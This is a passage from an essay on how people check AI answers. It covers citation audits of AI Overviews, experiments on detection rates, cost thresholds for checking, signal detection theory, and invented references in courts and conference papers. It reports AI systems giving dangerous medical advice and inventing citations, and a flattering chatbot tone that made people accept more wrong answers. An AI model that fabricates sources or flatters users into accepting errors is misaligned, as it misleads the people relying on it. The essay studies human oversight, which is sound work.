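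Even the top of that range is far below the 89% that Xu and colleagues found. Agnoli and colleagues point to their harder questions and the different checking model as reasons for the gap. The two teams also counted support differently, since Agnoli and colleagues compared a statement only with the pages attached to it, while Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page cited in the overview. A true statement with its link in the wrong place would therefore fail Agnoli and colleagues' medical audit but pass Xu and colleagues' audit. The stricter rule is closer to the experience of a person who clicks the link beside a sentence, and the looser one is closer to that of a person who reads all the cited pages. Neither figure is a general error rate for AI Overviews.

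Factual claims without a citation made up 20.8% of all statements in the medical overviews, and 9.4% of the overviews cited nothing at all. Overviews without sources were more common for high-risk questions, such as those about possible emergencies, than for low-risk ones (17.6% against 6.4%), although the gap was much smaller among short, single questions. A person who gets an answer without sources has no links to check and has to start with an independent search.

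Agnoli and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against the physicians' marking schemes. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. The completeness score is probably a little low, because the physicians had written their schemes for somewhat longer answers. For 2,065 questions, the physicians had named specific inaccurate or harmful claims to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews made at least one. One example of the dangerous advice is to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days.

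Overviews whose cited pages supported more of their statements did not score higher for accuracy and completeness (a correlation of 0.01, where 1 would be a perfect match). Overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them. One explanation Agnoli and colleagues consider is that the model writes the answer mostly from what it learned in training and then looks for pages to cite.

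Checking citations is still worthwhile. Omissions accounted for 89% of the accuracy points the overviews lost, and checking whether a page supports the sentences in an answer tells you very little about what the answer left out. The comparison is also between whole overviews, so it doesn't show that an unsupported claim is as likely to be true as a supported one. But the comparison is a strong argument for the independent search, which people are most tempted to skip once all the links have checked out.

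### How well people do it

So far, models have done most of the labelling. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested how well people do it, and which kinds of help make them better or worse at it. They recruited 162 American adults online and asked each to judge 15 answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. Some answers were short facts, such as where a study took place, and others summarised its findings. On average, 30% were wrong. The researchers had a model write plausible false answers, then edited them to match the true ones in format and detail.

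They randomly assigned people to three groups of 54, each with a different aid. One group had the full article. Another had three paragraphs that a standard search algorithm picked because they shared the most important words with the answer. The third had a language model's explanation of the answer but not the article.

| Aid | Time per answer | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Detection rate (derived) | False-alarm rate (derived) |
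|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 s | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% | 9% |
| Three passages | 33.0 s | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% | 16% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 s | 80.8% | 86.5% | 41% | 2% |

The explanation nearly halved the time, and the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. But accuracy alone doesn't show how well people checked the answers, because 70% of the answers were right and a person who accepted all of them without reading them would have scored 70%. A checker also needs to know how many of the wrong answers people caught (the detection rate) and how many of the right ones they rejected (the false-alarm rate).

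The last two columns are arithmetic from the group means, not figures that Irons and colleagues report. Call the detection rate *d* and the false-alarm rate *f*. With 30% of answers wrong:

- accuracy = 0.7(1 − *f*) + 0.3*d*
- acceptance = 0.7(1 − *f*) + 0.3(1 − *d*)

Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves 0.3(2*d* − 1). For the explanation group, accuracy minus acceptance is 0.808 − 0.865, or −0.057, which makes *d* about 0.41. Putting that into either equation gives an *f* of about 0.02. These results are approximate because the means are rounded and the 30% is an average. Irons and colleagues tested accuracy on the wrong answers alone and found it significantly lower with explanations than with either of the other aids. The gap between 74% and 81% is much smaller and may be due to chance.

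In a batch of 100 such answers, 30 of them wrong, people given the explanation would accept about 18 of the wrong answers. People given the full article would accept about eight, and people given the passages about six. But people given the passages would also reject about 11 of the 70 right answers, compared with six for the article and one for the explanation. Which aid is better depends on whether accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a right one does more harm.

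The group that missed the most errors was about as confident as the other two, with all three averaging 4.1 or 4.2 out of 5. People given explanations also trusted the AI that had produced the answers more, rating their trust at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for those given the article and 4.3 for those given the passages. Irons and colleagues suggest that people accepted more answers with the explanation because it recommended a verdict as well as supplying information.

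The three groups were about equally accurate on short facts. On lists and summaries, which require readers to combine several parts of the article, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with the explanation. They were also somewhat more accurate than people with the passages, but not significantly so after correction for multiple comparisons. People with the passages tended to reject these longer answers, perhaps because three paragraphs didn't contain everything they needed. They may have treated "not in these paragraphs" as "not in the article", a mistake readers can also make when labelling a claim "not addressed". The analysis was exploratory, but it supports using passages to check a date or a place and the whole document to check a summary.

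The study's biggest limitation is how it produced the explanations. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they used the same model that had extracted the answers and instructed it to justify them. Although the model sometimes argued against a false answer anyway, the 41% comes from participants who read explanations that mostly argued for the answer. A model instructed to look for mistakes might help people more.

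The participants were also members of the public who read three popular science articles with nothing at stake, so professional checkers may do better. On the other hand, the researchers excluded responses from people who hadn't opened the aid, and people who never click on a link will catch fewer errors than those counted in the detection rates.

At the measured 45.8 seconds a claim, checking all 12.9 claims in an average AI Overview would take about ten minutes. A thorough check would take longer, because the participants already had the right document in front of them and didn't have to judge who wrote it or search for what was missing. The parent with the bumped child can save most of that time by checking only the two claims she needs tonight, as long as she spends some of the time saved looking for the warning signs.

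## Deciding which answers to check

The parent with the bumped child could put off checking three of her five claims because she knew what she had to decide that night. People who use a chatbot all day can't check everything, so they have to make that kind of choice quickly and often. Yazan and colleagues cite research by Joko and colleagues that found claims worth checking in 88% of utterances in information-seeking tasks.

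### Doubt, checking and reliance

Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. A person doubts an answer when she recognises that it may be wrong or may need checking. She checks it when she compares it with at least one other source, though she may still miss an error. She relies on it when it affects her decision. A person may therefore leave an answer unchecked without trusting it, or trust it without acting on it.

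Any of these can happen without the others. One reader of Copilot's bird flu answer might suspect that the vaccine trial is old but act on the answer anyway because she is in a hurry. Another might look the trial up, find the same 2006 article and be reassured. A third might reject the whole answer without checking it because he dislikes chatbots, and he would be the only one of the three to avoid the mistake.

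Most research measures only whether people end up relying on an answer. All 18 studies in Blanchard and colleagues' table examine reliance, while six examine checking and two examine doubt. If a new interface makes people accept fewer wrong answers, researchers who recorded only what people accepted can't tell whether they checked more carefully or became suspicious of everything, which would lead them to reject more right answers too.

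A reader may doubt an answer because of what it says, for example when it contradicts something she already knows. She may also doubt it because of its subject, if she knows that figures, policy terms, medical guidance and citations are more likely to be wrong or to do harm. A fluent error contains nothing to make her suspicious, so the subject ought to be the better guide to what needs checking. Nobody knows how much people use it that way. Blanchard and colleagues found no study that gave people both risky and safe subjects and compared how closely they examined the answers.

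### When a check pays

A check is worth making when it prevents more loss than it causes. Suppose a claim has a probability *p* of being wrong, and that acting on it if it is wrong would cost *L*. A checker who catches a share *d* of wrong claims prevents an expected loss of *p* × *d* × *L*. She spends time worth *c*. She also rejects a share *f* of right claims by mistake, and each of these false alarms costs *F*. The check pays when:

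*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *F*

Two earlier results give a rough estimate of when checking an answer is worth the cost. Xu and colleagues found that the cited pages didn't support 11% of the claims in AI Overviews. In a study by Irons and colleagues, people given three passages from the source took 33 seconds per answer and caught about 81% of the wrong ones. At $30 an hour, 33 seconds of work costs 27.5 cents. If an uncaught error costs *L* and we ignore false alarms, the check pays when 0.11 × 0.81 × *L* is more than $0.275, or when *L* is more than about $3.09.

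Many decisions pass that test. A parent deciding whether to ring a doctor has far more than $3 at stake, while somebody settling an argument about an actor's age probably doesn't. A small chance of a large loss can also justify a check. If an error would do $10,000 of damage one time in a thousand, its expected cost is $10, and the claim is worth 33 seconds of checking. An error in a claim that affects no decision does no damage, so the claim isn't worth checking.

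The $3 threshold is sensitive to the checking time used to calculate it. Irons and colleagues averaged the time only over correct judgements, and their participants had the passages in front of them. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who checked claims against ten paragraphs from Wikipedia took 2.53 minutes per claim. With that time and everything else unchanged, the threshold would be about $14.20.

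A higher chance of error lowers the threshold. After correction, the audit of medical overviews by Agnoli and colleagues implies that the attached pages failed to support about 43% of statements, which would lower the threshold to about 78 cents. Both rates are proxies for the error rate in the formula, because they measure whether the pages support a statement, not whether it is correct.

False alarms affect whether a check is worth its cost. People with the three passages rejected about 16% of correct answers. If 11% of claims are wrong, a checker who performs like them will catch about nine errors in every 100 claims and wrongly reject about 14 correct ones. Each false alarm costs $1 if she spends two minutes looking the claim up again, and $5 if she spends ten. The table shows how much an uncaught error must cost for a check to be worthwhile, using the times and error rates of Irons and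 colleagues' participants with each aid.

| Cost of one false alarm | Threshold with three passages | Threshold with the full article |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $3.09 | $4.69 |
| $1 | $4.68 | $5.67 |
| $5 | $11.08 | $9.61 |

The threshold for the full article starts higher because the article takes longer to read. It ends lower because people who had the article rejected only about 9% of right answers.

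If rejecting a right claim does as much harm as accepting a wrong one, checking against the passages is never worthwhile, even when it takes no time. This may be the case for a patient who talks herself out of correct advice to go to hospital. She can avoid this by treating a failed check as a reason to look further before she acts. A false alarm then takes only a few more minutes of her time, and checking becomes worthwhile under the formula.

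Few people could estimate the values the formula needs for a real answer. Published error rates are averages over thousands of questions, and any one question may be much easier or harder. People also seldom hear about the errors they missed, so they get little feedback on their own detection rate. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, people's confidence did not indicate how well they detected errors.

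The loss from a wrong answer is hard to estimate in advance, and somebody else may bear it. Blanchard and colleagues describe *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. A customer who expects a similar ruling has less reason to check the chatbot's answer than one who expects to pay for the mistake herself.

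### Who checks and who doesn't

Yazan and colleagues tracked people as they decided whether to check a chatbot's answers. The 199 paid online participants each answered six multiple-choice questions. Each question came with the chatbot's answer, which included links, and a button that opened a Google search. The chatbot was right on three questions, chosen at random, and wrong on the other three. Participants could also use any other site or chatbot, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

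One question was which non-primate animals first showed that they recognised themselves in a mirror. Bottlenose dolphins did so in a 2001 study, but the chatbot wrongly answered Asian elephants, the subject of a more famous study in 2006.

Most participants either checked every time or never did. Checking meant visiting at least one non-AI site, which was any page that wasn't a chatbot or an AI summary. Of the 199 participants, 82 did this for all six questions, 63 for none, and 54 for some. In the statistical model, the likelihood of visiting such a site varied enormously between people but hardly at all between questions. Whether the chatbot's answer was correct made no detectable difference.

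People were somewhat more likely to visit non-AI sites when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot. But people who thought this rejected more of the chatbot's right answers as well as more of its wrong ones, and were slightly less accurate overall, so their impression was a poor guide to its errors. People who felt more familiar with a topic were more likely to accept a wrong answer about it. Average familiarity was only about 2 on a scale of 1 to 7, so this result may not apply to experts.

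Trust in chatbots was the strongest predictor of visits to non-AI sites. People who trusted chatbots more visited fewer of these sites and fewer other AI tools, but were more likely to send messages to the chatbot that had given them the answer. Participants reported their trust after the six questions, so checking could also have affected trust. Someone who had checked every answer and found several wrong might well have reported less trust as a result. Yazan and colleagues instead treat trust as an attitude that people brought to the experiment, and their questionnaire did ask about chatbots in general.

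The experiment gave people little reason to vary their behaviour, because every question carried the same reward of 10 pence. The all-or-nothing pattern therefore need not mean that they failed to think about each question. With the chatbot wrong half the time, a perfect check would have gained a participant 5 pence on average, which is what the study paid for about 14 seconds of work at £12.50 an hour. On money alone, the 63 people who opened no ordinary website chose reasonably, and the 82 who always did must have wanted to be right for some other reason.

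Participants who opened more non-AI pages when checking answers were no more accurate, although consulting another AI source did predict accuracy. Yazan and colleagues suggest that participants anchored on the chatbot's answer and accepted one matching page as confirmation. The choice of questions probably contributed too. The researchers took the chatbot's wrong answers from the most common misleading search results, so a quick search could easily turn up the same mistake. For example, a participant who searched for the mirror test might have found several pages about elephants.

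Only about 1% of the non-AI pages that participants visited came from the chatbot's links, so few of them can have checked whether the cited sources supported the answer.

Half the experiment tested the chatbot's tone. For some participants, it opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further. After adjustment for other factors, their odds of agreeing with its wrong answers were about twice those of people who saw the neutral version. The estimated effect on agreement with right answers was nearly as large but just missed statistical significance. The friendlier tone may therefore have made people more willing to agree in general, rather than worse at spotting errors. It had no detectable effect on whether they checked the answers.

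People's accounts of their checking matched the browsing records poorly. Yazan and colleagues asked all participants how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, and classed 115 replies as describing checks that depended on the circumstances. But only 54 participants had visited non-AI sites for some questions and not others. The comparison is rough because some of the 115 may have varied their use of other AI tools. One participant admitted, "I use chatgpt through my day, so I kind of blindly trust it".

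These figures probably overstate how much people check at home. The page invited participants to search the web, and most people who started the survey quit when they learned they had to install the extension.

### What clicks and surveys show

Records of ordinary browsing show much less checking. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, analysed a month of browsing by 900 American adults. People clicked on a source cited in an AI Overview in about 1% of their visits to pages that had one. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview. They also ended their browsing session more often on pages with an overview (26% of visits, compared with 16%).

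The 1% figure is probably too low. The searches took place in March 2025, but the researchers collected the results pages on 10 and 11 April and recorded at most three sources for each overview. They counted a click only if the next page a person visited matched one of those sources. Xu and colleagues found that an overview's links almost always changed from one day to another, so some clicks on cited sources would not have been counted. Even if the true figure is several times higher, very few readers open the sources.

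Chapekis and colleagues couldn't show that overviews caused the drop in clicks, because the searches that produce overviews differ from other searches. Agarwal and Sen (2026) tested this in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, with an experiment funded by the Indian School of Business, where Agarwal works. They recruited 1,065 Americans who agreed to install a browser extension for two weeks. For one group, the extension removed the overviews and moved the other results up. A second group saw Google as usual, and a third, smaller group had to use Google's conversational AI Mode.

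For searches that would have produced an overview, removing it raised clicks on unpaid results from 0.38 to 0.61 per search. In a later summary of the experiment, Agarwal and Sen slightly revised their estimates, reporting that overviews cut these clicks by 39.8% and increased searches without any click by 34.5%. Links inside the overviews received about 8% of all clicks. This is consistent with Pew's 1%, which is a share of visits, because most visits ended without a click on any result.

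A drop in clicks doesn't always mean that people are checking fewer answers. With a list of links, people open a page mainly to get the answer, and they see who wrote it and when without meaning to check anything. An overview gives them the answer without their seeing those details. People who click less may doubt the answers just as much as before, or may not be relying on them at all. Counts of searches that end without a click are even harder to interpret. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites an estimate by the research company SparkToro that up to 68% of American Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to a website. But that figure covers every kind of search, including many whose answers nobody would need to check.

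People report more checking than these records show. The Brussels Times describes a British survey in which 26% of users said they click a chatbot's links to verify its answers, compared with 34% for Google's AI-assisted search and 41% for results without AI. The survey came from the Association of Online Publishers, whose members have a commercial interest in how often readers click. The newspaper names no other funder and gives no sample size.

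The 26% is a share of people, so it is compatible with clicks in a very low share of visits. Someone who opens one link in 50 answers can truthfully say that she clicks on links to verify answers. The survey also found that 37% of respondents didn't realise that AI can make errors, which is harder to attribute to the wording of the question. Those people have no reason to check an answer, even when a lot is at stake.

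### Saving effort or trusting too much

People may leave answers unchecked because checking isn't worth their time. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out that people have limited time and mental capacity, and may fall back on a model's output when a task demands more than they can manage. They add that people rely on systems to save time or reduce their workload, so reliance isn't proof of trust. On this reading, a person who skips the links has informally made roughly the same calculation as the formula.

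Some experiments support this. Yazan and colleagues describe a study by Kaiser and colleagues in which people used either Google or ChatGPT to choose the best of several options. The ChatGPT users visited fewer websites and did no worse. In another study by Liang and colleagues, people using Microsoft's Bing Chat made less effort than people using ordinary Bing search and performed about as well. It was sensible to skip the extra pages if they would have added nothing.

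But people may also skip checks because they trust the answers too much. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) compared a search tool built on a language model with a traditional search engine on tasks where people researched cars. The model occasionally gave wrong information about the cars. According to Yazan and colleagues, people using the model-based tool tended to accept its first answer, even on difficult tasks where their accuracy was low. Blanchard and colleagues add that these people reported a more satisfying experience even when their decisions were less accurate.

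That last result weakens an argument for the effort-saving view. Agarwal and Sen found that people were about as satisfied with search whether or not they saw overviews, but this doesn't show that the missing clicks did them no harm, because people can be satisfied with an answer they don't know is wrong. Yazan and colleagues also cite an experiment on medical questions by Kim and colleagues, in which people with access to AI checked significantly less and gave less accurate answers than people without it.

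Both explanations can be true of one person. Somebody who skips a check because her chatbot has usually been right is both saving effort and trusting the chatbot. But the explanations predict different behaviour when the stakes rise. A person who was only saving effort should start checking, while a person who trusts the chatbot too much will carry on as before. The existing experiments don't show which happens. Yazan and colleagues kept the reward the same for every question, and the studies in Blanchard and colleagues' review didn't compare risky topics with safe ones. A good test would give the same people trivial and high-stakes questions, then record which sources they opened as well as what they decided.

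For now, saving effort is a good explanation for why people don't check an actor's age. It is a much less convincing defence of not checking medical answers, where errors are more common and do more harm. The browsing records also suggest that checking is largely a personal habit. Someone who reasonably skips checking the answers to 50 trivial questions a week may do the same with a serious one, and if she never checks, she will seldom find an error that would make her change the habit.

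People can guard against this by choosing what to check before they see an answer, so that its tone and fluency can't influence the choice. The poultry farmer might decide to open the official notice whenever an answer concerns the law or the health of her flock, and to leave other answers unchecked. If she also occasionally checks an answer that looks fine, she will start to learn how often such answers are wrong.

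## Which errors human checkers catch and which they miss

Occasionally checking answers that look fine teaches a person how often such answers are wrong, but only for the kinds of error her check can reveal. If the poultry farmer only ever opens the linked page, she will find misquotations but won't learn that a newer notice exists. It therefore makes sense to sort errors by what a person has to do to find them.

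### What it takes to see an error

Most of these examples come from the answers about a child's bumped head.

| What reveals the error | Example |
|---|---|
| Reading the answer | One line says to keep the child awake and another says he can sleep as usual |
| Opening the cited source | The answer allows rugby after a week, but the leaflet it cites says three |
| Searching further | The answer leaves out the warning signs of a serious injury |
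| Expert knowledge | The answer recommends fortnightly blood tests for a drug that can become toxic within days |
| Nothing yet | The answer repeats advice that all current sources give and later research will overturn |

Readers respond to contradictions. Blanchard and colleagues describe a large experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, but people relied less on the wrong answers when the explanations were inconsistent. Outside an experiment, readers may not be looking for contradictions. Blanchard and colleagues cite research by Clare and Levine showing that people seldom ask whether a statement is true unless something prompts them.

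In another study from that review, Liu and colleagues planted plausible misinformation in a model's replies while 77 people solved quizzes, summarised articles and planned trips. The people who relied on the model most accepted false statements even after hesitating over them. They also tended to copy whole paragraphs and skip the step of understanding the task.

People catch most false statements when they have the right document open, as they did in the experiment by Irons and colleagues. Invented references should be even easier to catch, since a search for them finds nothing, but someone has to run the search. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes invented references as correctly formatted, suited to their context and nearly indistinguishable from real ones until a person looks them up. Even then, a quick search may not be enough. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit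 of references in computing education research, gives an example that would have passed a title search because the title and venue were real, although all the listed authors were wrong.

There is much less evidence on omissions, outdated sources and one-sided selection. In the studies that Blanchard and colleagues tabulate, researchers who planted errors used wrong answers or invented content. The closest evidence comes from Irons and colleagues, whose participants were less accurate and less confident when judging lists and summaries than when judging short facts. Irons and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people who worked from retrieved passages were faster than people who searched the full text, but missed more of the key information. Neither result shows how often people notice that an answer has left something out.

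Human checkers probably rarely notice what an answer leaves out. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, distinguishes whether a cue is available to the overseer from whether she can detect it. If an answer to a parent's question omits warning signs, it contains no cue that they are missing, so reading it more carefully won't help a parent who doesn't already know that such signs exist.

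### Whether expertise helps

A patient would probably see nothing odd about advice to have fortnightly blood tests. Agnoli and colleagues could identify such advice as dangerous by using physicians' marking schemes, but those schemes don't show how often a busy doctor would notice it in a fluent answer.

Experts also need to know where a system is likely to fail, and their training may not teach them this. Blanchard and colleagues cite a field experiment with management consultants as evidence that even domain experts may struggle to identify where AI performs poorly. In a study by Cabrera and colleagues, descriptions of where a system tended to fail helped people find its errors in three domains. A radiographer who has read a page about a tool's usual mistakes may therefore spot its errors better than a more senior colleague who hasn't, although nobody seems to have tested this.

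Published papers offer some indirect evidence. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers for *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They looked for references whose titles appeared in no index, and used the rise in such references since language models became common to estimate how many were invented. On arXiv, a collection of preprints (papers posted before any journal reviews them), last authors on papers with invented references had 62.1% fewer earlier publications than those on comparable papers. The gap was 27.4% in PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles.

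One explanation is that people who know a field recognise a title that doesn't belong in it. Another is that newer researchers may use language models more, and so have more invented references to catch. Zhao and colleagues raise both possibilities, but the records aren't enough to tell them apart.

Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, worries about where future experts will come from. He argues that reliable answers give people less reason to understand a subject, and that people who give up understanding become less able to do their professional duties. His argument is philosophical and includes no measurements. In a survey of knowledge workers that Blanchard and colleagues cite, people with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking, and people with more confidence in their own ability at the task reported more. This is consistent with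 Hila's argument, but the survey can't show whether the confidence or the difference in critical thinking came first.

Even experts miss errors that the current evidence doesn't reveal. When doctors still recommended waking children after a concussion, a parent who checked hospital websites would have found the same advice there. Such errors have no detection rate because checkers have nothing to check them against until the evidence changes.

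### Telling right from wrong, and being ready to object

A checker can catch more errors by getting better at telling wrong claims from right ones, or by objecting more often. Signal detection theory, which Green and Swets set out in a 1966 book, provides a separate measure of each.

The theory assumes that every claim arouses some degree of suspicion in the checker. Wrong claims arouse more on average, but some right claims arouse more than some wrong ones. Her sensitivity, *d′*, is the difference between the average suspicion that wrong claims arouse and the average that right claims arouse, measured in standard deviations. She objects whenever her suspicion passes a threshold, called the criterion, or *c*. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies the theory to models that check other models' work, describes the criterion as how much evidence of a problem the overseer requires before rejecting.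 A *c* of zero is neutral, and a positive *c* means she is reluctant to object.

Both come from the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. The function *z* turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1:

- *d′* = *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)
- *c* = −½ × [*z*(detection rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

For Irons and colleagues' participants who had the full article, the two *z* values are 0.63 and −1.33, so *d′* is about 2.0 and *c* is about 0.35.

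| Aid | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity (*d′*) | Threshold (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 74% | 9% | 2.0 | 0.35 |
| Three passages | 81% | 16% | 1.9 | 0.07 |
| Model's explanation | 41% | 2% | 1.8 | 1.15 |

These figures are a rough reconstruction from group means, and Irons and colleagues report none of them. The reconstruction also treats each group as one person, although its members surely had different thresholds. The small differences in *d′* are not meaningful, because the explanation group's *d′* would be 2.1 if its false-alarm rate were really 1% and 1.6 if it were 3%.

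The difference in threshold is much larger. The model predicts that if the explanation group had kept its sensitivity but objected as readily as the people with the full article, it would have caught about 71% of wrong answers instead of 41%, and rejected about 10% of right ones. On this account, people given explanations could tell right answers from wrong ones almost as well as the others, but were far more reluctant to object.

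People may also have reached the same detection rate by simply following the explanations, without judging anything for themselves. The explanations sometimes argued against a false answer, and if they did so for about 40% of the false answers, following them would produce the same rate. In that case, being more willing to object would not have helped, because the explanations for the other false answers gave people no grounds for objecting. The group means can't distinguish between the two accounts. To do that, a study would have to record what each explanation argued and what each person then did.

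Telling people to be suspicious lowers their threshold for calling something an error, so they catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. Only better evidence or more skill increases their sensitivity, which is their ability to tell errors from correct answers. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which 400 people solved problems with advice from a language model. All three measures the researchers tried, including a permanent disclaimer, reduced overreliance in at least some conditions, but they generally failed to make people better at telling good advice from bad.

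Studies of generated text seldom report sensitivity and threshold separately. An exception in the same review is by Pak and colleagues, who mixed a chatbot's invented answers with correct ones in a difficult quiz. Their title, *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, seems to conflict with the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, in which participants agreed more with a chatbot's wrong answers when it was friendlier. Politeness and flattery may have different effects, or the two quizzes may have been too different to compare.

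### When wrong claims are rare

A workplace checker may see far fewer errors than Irons and colleagues' participants did. If so, a smaller share of her objections will be correct, even if her skill stays the same. The table applies the full-article rates to 1,000 claims.

| Wrong claims in 1,000 | Caught | Missed | Right claims flagged | Flags that are real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 221 | 79 | 64 | 78% |
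| 110 | 81 | 29 | 81 | 50% |
| 50 | 37 | 13 | 87 | 30% |
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 91 | 8% |

If 50 of the claims are wrong, she misses 13 of them and wrongly flags 87 correct ones, making 100 mistakes in total. Someone who accepted every claim without checking would make only 50. If ten claims are wrong, fewer than one in ten of her flags marks a real error, and a colleague who has to follow up the flags may soon stop taking them seriously.

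*Testing Our Foundations* shows how much work finding invented references can take. The researchers checked 464 candidate references by hand and confirmed 30 as invented, or about one in 15. They were conservative, so a few of the others may have been invented too.

A checker who wants to make fewer mistakes should therefore object less often when errors are rare. With *p* again as the share of claims that are wrong, *L* as the cost of a missed error and *F* as that of a false alarm, the threshold that keeps the total cost lowest is, according to the theory:

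*c* = (1/*d′*) × ln[((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (*F*/*L*)]

If 5% of claims are wrong and missing a wrong claim is as bad as flagging a right one, the best threshold for a checker with a *d′* of 2.0 is about 1.5. In 1,000 claims, she would flag only about six of the 950 right ones, but she would also catch just 15 of the 50 wrong ones. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold falls back to zero. Letting rare errors through is therefore sensible in a pub quiz but dangerous in a hospital, and a checker who has drifted into the habit may not notice whether it suits her task.

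Psychologists have studied how people miss rare targets in images for about two decades, because radiologists and baggage screeners look for things that are rarely there. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which the share of targets people missed was four times as large when targets appeared in 1% of trials as when they appeared in 50%. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of trials or fewer. Training does not remove the effect, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and American airport screeners.

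Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Some think people get into the habit of answering "nothing there" and do it too quickly. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, mainly blame lapses of attention, after an experiment in which 60 people searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. A checker whose mind is wandering won't catch more errors just by resolving to be strict.

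The effect is also hard to reduce. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slowing people down and having two people search together. Detection increased only when they inserted bursts of trials with frequent targets and told people how they had done. False alarms increased too, as they would if people had lowered their threshold for reporting a target.

Older research on vigilance, in which people watch for an occasional signal, found a similar pattern. Detection gets worse as signals become rarer and the watch gets longer, according to the summary in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026). But *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that the signals in those experiments vanish, while a radiologist can look at an image for as long as she likes. A person checking a written answer can also keep looking, so the picture-search experiments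 are probably the better guide. They are still imperfect, because looking for a knife in an X-ray of a bag doesn't involve comparing two texts.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that gives people generated answers with the same kinds of error at different rates, say 30%, 5% and 1%. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, gives some idea of what such an experiment might find. Participants adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. One participant asked an agent to implement something, tried a few functions and moved on without reading the code. Some accounts suggested that people could stop paying attention without noticing it at the time. It is plausible, but not established, that a run of good answers raises confidence, so that people will check less as models improve and miss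 a larger share of the errors that remain.

Some professional checkers already look for errors that are about as rare as cancers in breast screening. Zhao and colleagues estimate that by August 2025, 0.39% of references in arXiv and 0.27% in PubMed Central were invented. Breast screening finds cancer in 0.3% to 0.4% of women. A detection rate of 74%, measured when nearly a third of answers were wrong, may not hold for a reviewer who reads hundreds of genuine references for every invented one.

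### Invented references in professional work

Courts provide the best-known cases. Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that somebody had relied on material invented by AI. The database held an estimated 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

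In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) provisionally classes 64% of his 100 entries as involving people or companies without a lawyer, and 18% as involving lawyers or their firms. The tracker includes suspected and disputed cases, and Lee warns that an entry doesn't establish that anyone used AI.

Judges have also missed invented material, even in their own orders. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes how, in October 2026, an American appeals court took a case away from a Mississippi judge whose temporary restraining order cited a decision that didn't exist. The order also contained invented extracts from the legislation and statements by fictitious people. A law clerk had drafted it with an AI tool, and the judge said the draft should never have been filed.

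People can miss errors even when they have just been warned about them. In June 2026 Masnick reported on Techdirt that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, had been caught citing cases that didn't exist. Their corrected brief contained more of them, although searching for each citation would have exposed the fakes.

Consultants at KPMG, one of the largest firms, made the same mistake in a report on AI (Hale, 2026, *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...AI hallucinations*).

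Academic reviewers sometimes miss invented citations, which is more surprising because assessing papers is their job. GPTZero, a company that sells AI detection, scanned 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. According to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), GPTZero found 100 invented citations in 53 of them, and three to five expert reviewers had assessed each of those papers. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three language-technology conferences over two years. About half were from EMNLP 2025 alone.

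These reviewers knew the subject, but detecting an invented reference usually requires looking it up, which anyone can do. Experts may even be less likely to search, if a familiar author and a sensible title are enough to reassure them.

### What the counts leave out

Charlotin's database contains only errors that one person missed, somebody else later caught and a court then wrote about. It leaves out invented cases that a lawyer checked and deleted, and those that the lawyer, opposing counsel and the judge all missed. So nobody can use it to work out a detection rate, or to tell whether lawyers check better than people who represent themselves.

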